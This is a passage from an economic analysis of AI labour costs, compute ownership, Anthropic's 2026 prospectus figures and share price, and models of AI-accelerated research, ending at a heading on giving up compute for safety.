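| A person redoes every rejected task | $48.23 |

A year of falling prices at Epoch's rate saves the customer $3.32, about half of what better results would save. The last row matters because retries help only when failures are partly due to luck. If the agent misinterprets the job, it will probably fail again, and a person has to do the work.

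Mistakes the checker misses would raise all of these figures. If 2% of accepted tasks contained an error that cost the firm $1,000, the average task would cost another $20, nearly doubling the original figure.

Spending more on inference can therefore make the finished work cheaper. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent fixed one poorly specified software fault in 47% of attempts at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. In the example here, tripling the inference bill to $7.20 would lower the cost per accepted task to $20.74 if it raised acceptance from two thirds to 95%. Customers whose staff have to check everything have a good reason to buy the best model available, even when a much cheaper one can do most of the work.

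### What compute would be worth if AI could do everything

With full human-level AI, checking would no longer need a person, and the only cost of automated labour would be compute. The price of compute would then depend on what else people could use it for. Restrepo models this formally, though his definition of AGI is broader than the one used here because it includes physical work.

Each kind of work in the model can be done by people or by machines. A person does one unit per hour, and α is the amount of compute that a machine needs to do the same unit. If people supply L hours and machines use Q units of compute, the total amount of work done is

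L + Q/α.

α is infinite for work that no AI can do. AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work, so that enough compute could replace any worker. The economy has a limited but growing amount of compute to divide among these uses.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work, which an earlier draft, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), called accessory work. A growing economy needs ever more bottleneck work, and if the supply stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. He suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, without the price of that work soaring. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, the work of academic economists.

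Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may keep doing some of it alongside them. If people alone produced energy, for example, while machines did everything else, more compute would increase everything except energy. Energy work would then become more valuable until it made sense to move some compute into it.

From then on, an hour of a person's bottleneck work is worth exactly as much as the compute that would replace it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

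Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute needed to replace all the workers, and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A worker's wage is A times the compute that he or she saves.

Suppose an extra chip-hour adds $3 of output, and replacing an engineer for an hour takes ten chip-hours. The engineer then earns $30 an hour. No employer would pay $35, since $30 of compute does the same job, and competition between employers prevents them from paying much less. Now suppose replacing a potter for an hour takes 20 chip-hours, worth $60 in other uses, but customers value an hour of pottery at $25. The potter keeps the job and earns $25 an hour, because the compute needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere.

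Wages stop growing in this world while output keeps growing with compute. If it would take 100 units of compute to replace all the workers and the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 they receive 1%, even though their hourly pay hasn't changed. The owners of the compute receive the rest. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AGI, because some of them could go back to producing things the old way. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if those workers need land or another scarce resource that the AI economy also uses.

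Restrepo's model has no AI developer in it. Everyone can use the recipe for AGI and markets are competitive, so nobody earns anything from having discovered it. The model therefore describes the economy after any lead has disappeared. Only its account of the transition tells us much about the years before that. If compute is plentiful and automation is waiting on new algorithms, a group of workers sees its wage drop suddenly when an algorithm can do the last of its tasks. The wage falls from a level that reflects how scarce their skill was to the cost of the compute that replaces them. A single developer who owned that algorithm could charge close to the old wage and keep much of the difference. If compute is the scarce input instead, the group's wage is at first lower than the cost of the compute needed for that last task. Employers automate the task only once the two are equal, so there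 is no gap for a developer to collect.

Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His conclusion is unfavourable for a developer that rents its chips.

### Who gets paid for the compute?

Scarce compute has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. In the bookkeeping example, reconciling the accounts took $1 of inference. If another customer would pay $5 for the same chip time, the job costs the developer $5, even if it owns the chips. The cost also exceeds $1 if the developer's own researchers could put the chips to more valuable use. Automated labour can therefore cost far less than a wage, but it won't be free while compute is scarce, and it will go first to the jobs worth the most per chip-hour.

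The owner of the chips is well placed to collect that value, and is usually not the developer. Five very large cloud and internet companies own more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025. Google is an exception among the leading developers because it is also one of those cloud companies, so it can keep income that Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay to a supplier.

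Suppliers appear from their accounts to have done well so far. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported a gross margin of 75% for the year to January 2025, so it kept 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of about 37% in 2024. If a developer pays $1 to a cloud company with that margin, about 37 cents is operating profit. If another 40 cents pays for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia keeps 30 cents of that as gross profit. About two thirds of the developer's cost would then be other companies' margins.

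Not all of that is rent in the sense used here. Nvidia has to pay for its research out of its gross profit, and cloud companies need a return on their heavy investment in buildings and chips. Amazon's figure also covers ordinary cloud services, which may well be more profitable than renting out AI chips. Still, the amounts are large. Official statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that this has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $90 billion a year, nearly three times what Anthropic would take in annually at its pace in the first half of 2026.

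These margins fit Restrepo's prediction that income flows to compute, but they don't confirm it. In his model, the owners of compute have no market power and earn money only because compute is scarce. Nvidia also benefits from having few good competitors. If cloud companies designed chips as good as Nvidia's, its margin could shrink without any change in how much AI work the world could do, and the income would move to the cloud companies, the AI developers or their customers.

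The shortage of chips may not last. The chips now on order could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, according to Epoch AI, which asks whether there will be enough work for them. If there isn't, chip owners will have to cut their prices. Developers would then pay less to run their agents, but if they were competing for the same customers, they would have to pass the savings on.

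## What do developers earn from it now, and what are investors paying for?

A developer can sell AI work in four ways. Take the bookkeeping job again, which costs $40 when a person does it and $1 of inference when a model does:

- The developer can charge by the token, say $5 for the tokens that the job uses. The customer pays whether or not the accounts come out right.
- It can sell a subscription, say $200 a month. An accountant who does 20 jobs a month costs the developer $20 to serve, and one who does 180 costs $180, so the developer will want to limit how much each subscriber uses.
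- It can charge by finished result, say $25 for each set of accounts that the customer accepts. If a third of attempts fail, the developer pays for the failures, and its inference cost rises to $1.50 per sale.
- It can open an accounting practice and compete with its own customers. It then keeps the whole fee, but it has to find clients and answer for mistakes, and the accountants who buy its tokens may switch to a rival.

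A developer that charges per result can base its price on wages, because the customer compares it with what a person would charge, whereas the price of tokens mostly depends on what other developers charge for them. With token pricing, a developer also earns less per job when its model becomes more efficient. If a new version needs half as many tokens, the customer's bill halves unless the developer raises its price per token.

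Anthropic earns nearly all its money from usage fees and subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, its usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion from a year earlier and its subscription revenue by $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Together, these increases total $30.7 billion and account for all of the company's growth. The usage figure may include a few contracts that pay by result, but there is no sign of a large business of that kind, or of income from competing in customers' industries. The investor and writer Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, puts the usage-based share of first-half revenue at about 80% and points out that falling token prices directly reduce this income.

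### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results on November 2. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, up 1,089% on the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which implies 2024 revenue of a little under $0.4 billion. The table shows what happened next. Some entries are the difference between two published figures.

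| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5bn | $4.4bn | 172% | −$5.2bn |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

In the third quarter, Anthropic fell back into an operating loss of $567 million, measured as revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest and financing. The amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations to charity. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have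 made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5.0 billion is the whole bill for short-term compute, so long contracts would have saved only part of it.

Anthropic prefers an adjusted profit figure that leaves out the donations and the shares it gives its staff. That profit was 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted margin makes the business look more profitable than it is. Cash flow is better evidence that the business can support itself for now. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, after using $2 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to the research firm Sacra.

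AI companies often announce "run-rate revenue" instead of revenue. This is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice what it had earned during that year, and passed $47 billion in May 2026. A run rate is useful for following a company that grows this fast, but it assumes customers will keep spending at the latest month's rate for a year.

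OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially to go public but has postponed the listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Until its prospectus is public, outsiders must rely on its announcements and on leaks, which often give run rates and can't be checked against audited accounts. The discussion of margins below therefore covers only one developer, whose customers are mainly businesses. OpenAI's costs could be quite different.

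### Why an $80.7 billion loss was mostly not a loss

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may swap the loan for ten shares. When a share is worth $10, the loan is worth $100. If the share price rises to $30, the loan is worth $300, and the company must record a $200 loss under accounting rules, even though no money has left it. The existing shareholders do lose something, since the investor will get $300 of shares for $100, but only because their own shares have tripled in value.

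Changes of this kind made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's first-half loss. Hindustan Times puts the same charge at $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting it from the net losses Mint reports leaves about $2.9 billion for 2024 and $7.6 billion for 2025, which better reflect how much the company was losing.

The notes and similar instruments account for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months, and the operating loss accounts for $1.3 billion. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from the accounting for financing deals with partners, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). These add up to about $2 billion more than the net loss, and interest income probably explains most of the difference. Kedrosky found $1.1 billion of interest income in the first half alone, more than the operating loss for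 that period.

### What an 85% margin leaves out

Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. It kept 85 cents of each dollar after that cost, up from 12 cents a year earlier, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates. The 85% is correct as a gross margin, but several large costs still come out of it:

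| Where each dollar of first-half revenue went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Inference for paying customers | 15 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 19 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 36 |
| Staff, share-based pay and everything else | 34 |
| Operating loss | −4 |

The partner fees go to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to their own cloud customers. These companies also sell Anthropic its compute and compete with it, and Amazon and Google have invested in it. After partner fees and marketing, 66 cents of each dollar remain.

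Whether to subtract the training compute as well depends on how long a model lasts. If Anthropic could sell one model for ten years, most of the training cost would be an investment, and 66% would be a fair guide to what the business could earn. If customers leave for a better model within months, training is a recurring expense. Anthropic looks closer to the second case, since it now releases improved models several times a year and research takes at least two thirds of its compute.

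Scarcity may also support the margin. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this held down the cost of serving them. A company that can't serve everyone also has little reason to cut prices. Pressure on prices has had only a small effect so far. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, less than 4% of the third-quarter total. But in September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor, and Fable 5.1, which is about 25% cheaper on typical work. Most of the effect of those cuts will show up later. Anthropic says it made them while preserving its margins. If so, its own costs fell too, and customers received much of the benefit.

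The accounts support the second of the five premises (low cost) fairly well and the third (the developer keeps a good share) only in part. Anthropic sells its models' work for far more than it spends on inference, but the difference goes to partners, chip suppliers and the next training run.

### Are customers replacing labour or buying a tool?

An AI developer's accounts don't directly show whether its customers are replacing workers or buying a tool for them. Suppose a firm has ten programmers who cost $200,000 each, and starts spending $300,000 a year on Claude. It might dismiss two programmers and save $400,000, or it might keep all ten and release more software. Anthropic receives $300,000 in either case. The difference affects how far Anthropic's revenue can grow, because a firm that replaces labour can pay for AI out of its wage bill, while a firm that buys a tool has to find new money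 for it and will want to see extra sales.

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much as a group, even after subtracting those who left. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) also reports that more than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Total revenue grew thirteenfold over the same period. If the retention figure covered all revenue, customers from a year earlier would account for about two thirds of the new total. Firms that tried Claude expanded their use of it very quickly, but they don't necessarily depend on it, since they may also be buying more from Anthropic's rivals.

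A rough calculation suggests that much of this spending hasn't replaced anybody. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $67.8 billion a year. Redwood Research estimated that AI does a task for about 3% of what a person would cost. If all of that revenue paid for work at that rate, Anthropic's customers would be getting work that would cost $2.3 trillion a year if people did it, a quarter of all white-collar pay in the United States. Employers have plainly not cut staff on that scale, so much of what they buy must be failed attempts, work that a person still checks or redoes, or work they would never have paid a person to do. If AI cost 20% of the wage instead, the same revenue would pay for about $340 billion of work, and job losses on that scale would be much harder to notice.

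The prospectus includes customer case studies, which Anthropic presumably chose because they went well. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), by the investment publisher Cabot Wealth, describes the results in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences as impressive, but those from other parts of the economy as "anything but". That is a problem for Anthropic, which justifies its spending by the value of all knowledge work. Most of the evidence so far comes from programming, where a computer can test much of the output, so people have less to check.

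Anthropic's pricing also suggests that it is mostly selling a tool. Customers pay for tokens and seats, much as they would for other software, and Anthropic would probably charge differently if it were already selling complete substitutes for employees.

### What the share price requires

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, above the range it had first proposed, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, 34% higher. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). At the opening price, it was worth about $2 trillion.

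Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to the company. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls this a record because it exceeds the $75 billion SpaceX raised when it listed in June. SpaceX later sold more shares, bringing its total to about $86 billion. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) also counts the $26 billion of shares Anthropic sold privately, which puts Anthropic's total above that figure too.

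To see what these prices require, divide the company's value by the number of years of profit that investors usually pay for, and then divide the profit by the margin:

revenue needed = value ÷ (price-earnings ratio × profit margin).

At 20 times earnings, a company worth $1.5 trillion needs $75 billion of profit a year. At a 25% margin, that takes $300 billion of revenue. The table compares that revenue with Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year and its $40 trillion estimate of the value of knowledge work.

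| Case, at 20 times earnings | Profit needed | Revenue needed | Multiple of current pace | Share of $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion, 25% margin | $75bn | $300bn | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| $2 trillion, 25% margin | $100bn | $400bn | 5.9 | 1.0% |
| $1.5 trillion, 15% margin | $75bn | $500bn | 7.4 | 1.25% |
| $1.5 trillion, earned only after five years | $121bn | $483bn | 7.1 | 1.2% |

The last row accounts for the return investors want while they wait. If they expect 10% a year, a company worth $1.5 trillion today has to be worth $2.4 trillion in five years. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, from the economics newsletter econjared (2026), makes a similar calculation with its own profit assumptions and concludes that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need $519 billion of revenue in 2031. That is $80 billion more than Google's current revenue and over 14 times Google's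 inflation-adjusted revenue five years after it listed. Reaching it from Anthropic's present pace of revenue would require growth of about 50% a year for five years. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, but no company has kept up anything like that growth at such a size.

None of these cases depends on human-level AI. A very successful software company that took about 1% of the value of knowledge work could justify the price, but so could a small chance of a much larger payoff. Suppose investors see a 90% chance that Anthropic becomes an ordinary technology giant worth $800 billion and a 10% chance that it reaches human-level AI first and becomes worth $8 trillion. The weighted average is $1.52 trillion, almost exactly the offer price. Someone who expects steady success without human-level AI could arrive at the same number, so we can't tell from the share price alone how many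 investors are paying for the chance that Anthropic gets there first.

Professionals also disagree about the price. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, estimated that a share was worth $92, more than the offer price but well below the opening price. He warned in The National that the cost of running the models and the state of competition remain very uncertain.

### What interest rates could reveal

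Long-term interest rates are a different test, because they depend on what people expect of the whole economy. In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + γ × g,

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is how impatient people are, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1.5, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 4%. The 5.3% growth that AI experts predicted in the survey cited by Graylin would give about 9%.

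Investors who feared that AI would kill everyone would also save less, which would push interest rates up. High rates would therefore suggest that investors expected something drastic, without showing whether they expected it to be good.

Higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today. A profit of $100 billion in ten years is worth $68 billion now at 4% and $42 billion at 9%. If everyone came to expect an AI boom, developers' expected profits would rise, but investors would discount them more heavily, so share prices might rise less than expected profits. If AI shares are very expensive while long-term real rates stay low, investors seem to be betting more on a profitable industry than on a transformed economy. This is only a rough test, because government borrowing, central banks and an ageing population also move interest rates, and many savers may not have thought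 about AI.

### How compute contracts raise the cost of waiting

Anthropic has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

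Over the rest of the period to 2030, the contracts come to about $116 billion a year. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of $200 billion a year to support them. That is about three times its present pace and two-thirds of the $300 billion that its share price requires. In the meantime, the company can draw on its cash and short-term investments, which stood at $131.9 billion at the end of September. The November share sales bring that to around $237 billion, a little over half of what it has to pay by 2030.

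Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, according to the terms listed by Tom's Hardware. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. That deal costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The agreements with Google and Amazon set minimum payments of well over $100 billion each, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the chips. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that 70% of the $630 billion committed under seven contracts in the first version of the prospectus was non-cancellable.

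Suppose a developer uses $6 billion of compute a month to train its next model and is considering a three-month delay to test it for safety. If it rents chips by the month, it can return them and save $18 billion. If it has signed a long contract, it pays the $18 billion anyway. The delay postpones income from the new model in both cases, but it postpones the cost only if the developer rents by the month. Money owed under the contract shouldn't affect the decision by itself, since the developer owes it either way, but the contract removes the saving from delaying. It can also make a delay threaten the company's survival, if the payments come due before the income meant to cover them.

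However, the developer might use the idle chips for something else. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and has had more demand than it can serve, so it could move chips from training to inference and sell more access to its existing models. As long as customers are waiting, the contracts make stopping training much less costly than stopping sales. The pressure becomes severe if demand disappears, or if a rival's better model attracts the customers while the developer waits.

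Long contracts also have an ordinary business purpose. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill doesn't rise and fall with sales in the meantime. When customers arrived faster than expected, revenue per dollar of compute climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company then had to rent extra chips at high prices, and the ratio fell to $1.72. The expense of running short helps explain why it has committed so far ahead. If it has now bought too much, the ratio will fall again because it will be paying for compute it doesn't need.

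### The bubble argument

According to the newsletter econjared, the gap between what AI companies spend and earn looks like a bubble, despite Anthropic's strong growth. It expects Anthropic to miss its implied revenue targets for several quarters before investors lower their expectations. If Anthropic's revenue in 2031 were $251 billion, roughly Meta's revenue today, the company would be worth $1 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and the fall could spread to other AI companies. The argument is about prices, and econjared accepts that AI may still transform the economy.

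The best argument against calling this a bubble is that some of the usual conditions for one are missing. Anthropic's revenue is several times the cost of serving its customers, its operations bring in more cash than they use, and it has little debt. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company could easily pay for its compute if revenue kept growing exponentially, but expresses less confidence that it will. If demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to saturation, the company could struggle to meet its commitments.

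Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and there are at least three possible explanations. The first is that demand is saturated, which would be bad news for every developer. The second, from Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic's models were temporarily weaker than its rivals', and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right, demand remains but a competitor is getting more of it. That would support the bubble argument in a different way, since investors in any one developer are paying for a lead that it may lose. The third explanation is that Anthropic ran out of chips. Its $5 billion of short-term compute fits this explanation best, because a company with too few customers would be unlikely to pay extra for capacity at short notice. But most of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and internal use, so it may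 have wanted some of those chips for its own work.

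## When is AI labour worth more to its developer than to a customer?

For each hour of compute, a developer chooses between selling its AI's work to customers and using that work for its own research, because a chip can't do both at once. Research brings in money later than sales do, and only if it makes the next model better or gets it finished sooner.

Suppose a cluster of chips would earn a developer $1 billion in a month from customers, after partner fees and the other costs of selling. If the developer's researchers use the cluster that month instead, the next model will be ready a month earlier. The present model earns $4 billion a month and the next one will earn $5.5 billion, so the extra month is worth $1.5 billion. The developer should keep the cluster because it will end up $500 million better off. The cost of the chips doesn't matter because the developer pays it in both cases.

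Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this answer. If the extra chips have only a 60% chance of saving the month, the expected value of using them for research falls to $900 million, and the developer should sell their use to customers instead. It should also sell the use of a second, identical cluster if that cluster would save only another half a month, worth $750 million. Research usually has diminishing returns like these, so even a developer that values it very highly will sell some of its compute. It should stop moving chips into research when the next chip would earn as much from customers as it would add in research value.

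On the other hand, $1.5 billion may be far too low. If finishing this model early also brings forward the next three by a month, and each of them adds another $1.5 billion to monthly profit, the month is worth $6 billion. Competition also affects the value of both uses. A price war might cut the cluster's earnings from $1 billion to $300 million, but it might also eliminate the profit on the next model. A developer has the strongest reason to keep its chips when many competitors match its present model but possibly none will match its next one.

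AI labour can also be worth more to its developer than to a customer because the developer can apply one discovery to every copy of its model. An agent that found a way to serve Anthropic's customers with 1% less compute would have saved the company about $24 million in the first half of 2026, and would save more as sales grew. A customer that used the same agent for bookkeeping would only get its own accounts reconciled.

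### What Anthropic gives up to do research

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute spending on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so it was presumably giving up sales to do research.

Those sales may have been worth a lot. Each dollar spent on inference brought in $6.84 of revenue, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. At that rate, moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers would have earned about $5.5 billion, so Anthropic behaved as if the research was worth more than that. The extra sales would probably have earned less, because the keenest customers already had access, some research can run at night when demand is low, and some training hardware may be poorly suited to inference. But even if the extra customers had paid only a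 fifth as much, they would have covered the cost of the compute.

Anthropic also reports what its own use of Claude would cost at the prices it charges customers. This amount first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). It grew more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices are a sensible measure if customers are waiting for the same chips, because Anthropic then gives up a sale each time an employee uses Claude. If the chips would otherwise be idle, Anthropic pays only for inference, about 15 cents per dollar of list price at the first-half ratio. Internal use worth $100 million at list prices therefore costs Anthropic between $15 million and $100 million.

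In the amended prospectus, Anthropic justifies this spending by its benefit to later models. Each version of Claude helps build the next, and the company believes that internal use "compounds these gains, continuously accelerating our pace of development". This is milder than the claim Mowshowitz found in the original filing, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop of using its models to build better ones. In both versions, the company expects part of the return on its research to come from faster research later.

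### When does research feedback accelerate?

Suppose AI does all of a developer's research on a fixed number of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work the developer gets from each chip. If it doubles, the same chips do research twice as fast. But ideas become harder to find, so the next doubling may take more research than the last.

Researchers summarise the balance between these two effects in a number, r. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and the AI does that research at twice the speed. It therefore takes

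2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

With fixed compute, progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point. Automated research can still be valuable if r is below 1. If AI gave the developer ten times as much research labour overnight, and progress sped up by the same factor, the first doubling would take about five weeks instead of a year. Each later doubling would take longer than the last, but the developer might have earned a good deal from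 the early burst.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general rule that covers the present case, in which people still do part of the research. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

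In their model, algorithmic efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if

(past discoveries → new discoveries) + (algorithms → AI capability) × (AI capability → new discoveries) > 1.

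If the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth gradually fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the last elasticity rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

The rule about r is a special case of this. In the standard economic model of research that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the rate of improvement is

L^λ × A^(1−β),

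where L is research labour, A is algorithmic efficiency, λ is the return to having more labour at once, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour and its amount grows in proportion to A, the rate becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The exponent is greater than 1 when λ is greater than β, and r is λ ÷ β.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Past discoveries alone don't seem to be enough to cause acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first elasticity in the sum is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find no acceleration from past discoveries alone. Any acceleration would have to come from AI's help with research.

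One estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. By this estimate, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% gains would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for 15% gains.

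On a logarithmic scale, the feedback is about 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be for acceleration to sustain itself. This is roughly comparable to an r of 0.6, but it reflects research that people still largely direct, so r could be higher once AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues call their figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

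A shortage of compute for experiments is probably the best reason to doubt that more automated researchers would bring proportionally faster progress. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1,000 chips for ten days, and a developer has 10,000 chips for research. It can run ten experiments at once, or about 365 a year, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. More or better researchers can choose more promising experiments and avoid mistakes, which might double or triple what the company learns from the same chips. After that, extra researchers have little to do. Automated researchers also run on chips, so each one leaves slightly less compute for experiments.

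If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level, the developer can run twice as many experiments at that level. But some discoveries may only show up in large models, and past algorithmic progress came while compute was also growing. Cunningham and colleagues leave open how well AI capability can substitute for compute in experiments. They also list other possible bottlenecks, such as data and human judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

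### What do Anthropic's own figures measure?

Anthropic's figures for its own engineers look much larger than a 9% gain. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share was above 90%, according to Rai, and each engineer's daily volume of code was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

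Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, though. AI can write long programs that researchers use for only one experiment, and it may write 500 lines where a person would have written 100. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, so their attention may have become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development as of September, up from none in February. Claude leads a task when it can do most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. About 90% of the work involves collaboration, in which Claude does large pieces under close direction. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering in August.

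An increase from nothing to 26% in about half a year is very fast, but we can't infer from it how much sooner the next model will arrive. If that 26% used to take 26% of the time and now took none, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest would raise that figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it. For research to go ten times as fast, Claude would have to eliminate 90% of the total time, which includes waiting for experiments to finish.

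The remaining work is also varied. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, it involves theorists, systems engineers, people who find or create training data, and safety teams, and some of these jobs will probably be easier to automate than others. Even so, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help.

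Anthropic has not found that any current model exceeds its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch. The company is still evaluating its data and says that future models may soon cross the threshold. It also admits that it has not always noticed large accelerations immediately.

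These statements are reasonably consistent. Anthropic has automated a large share of its coding and a growing share of its research tasks, but the overall pace has risen much less. A company selling shares has an incentive to exaggerate its feedback loop, but it would also be in legal trouble if it left a known risk out of its prospectus. The finding that no model has crossed the threshold deserves some weight because it doesn't help sell the shares.

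### Who should give up compute for safety?

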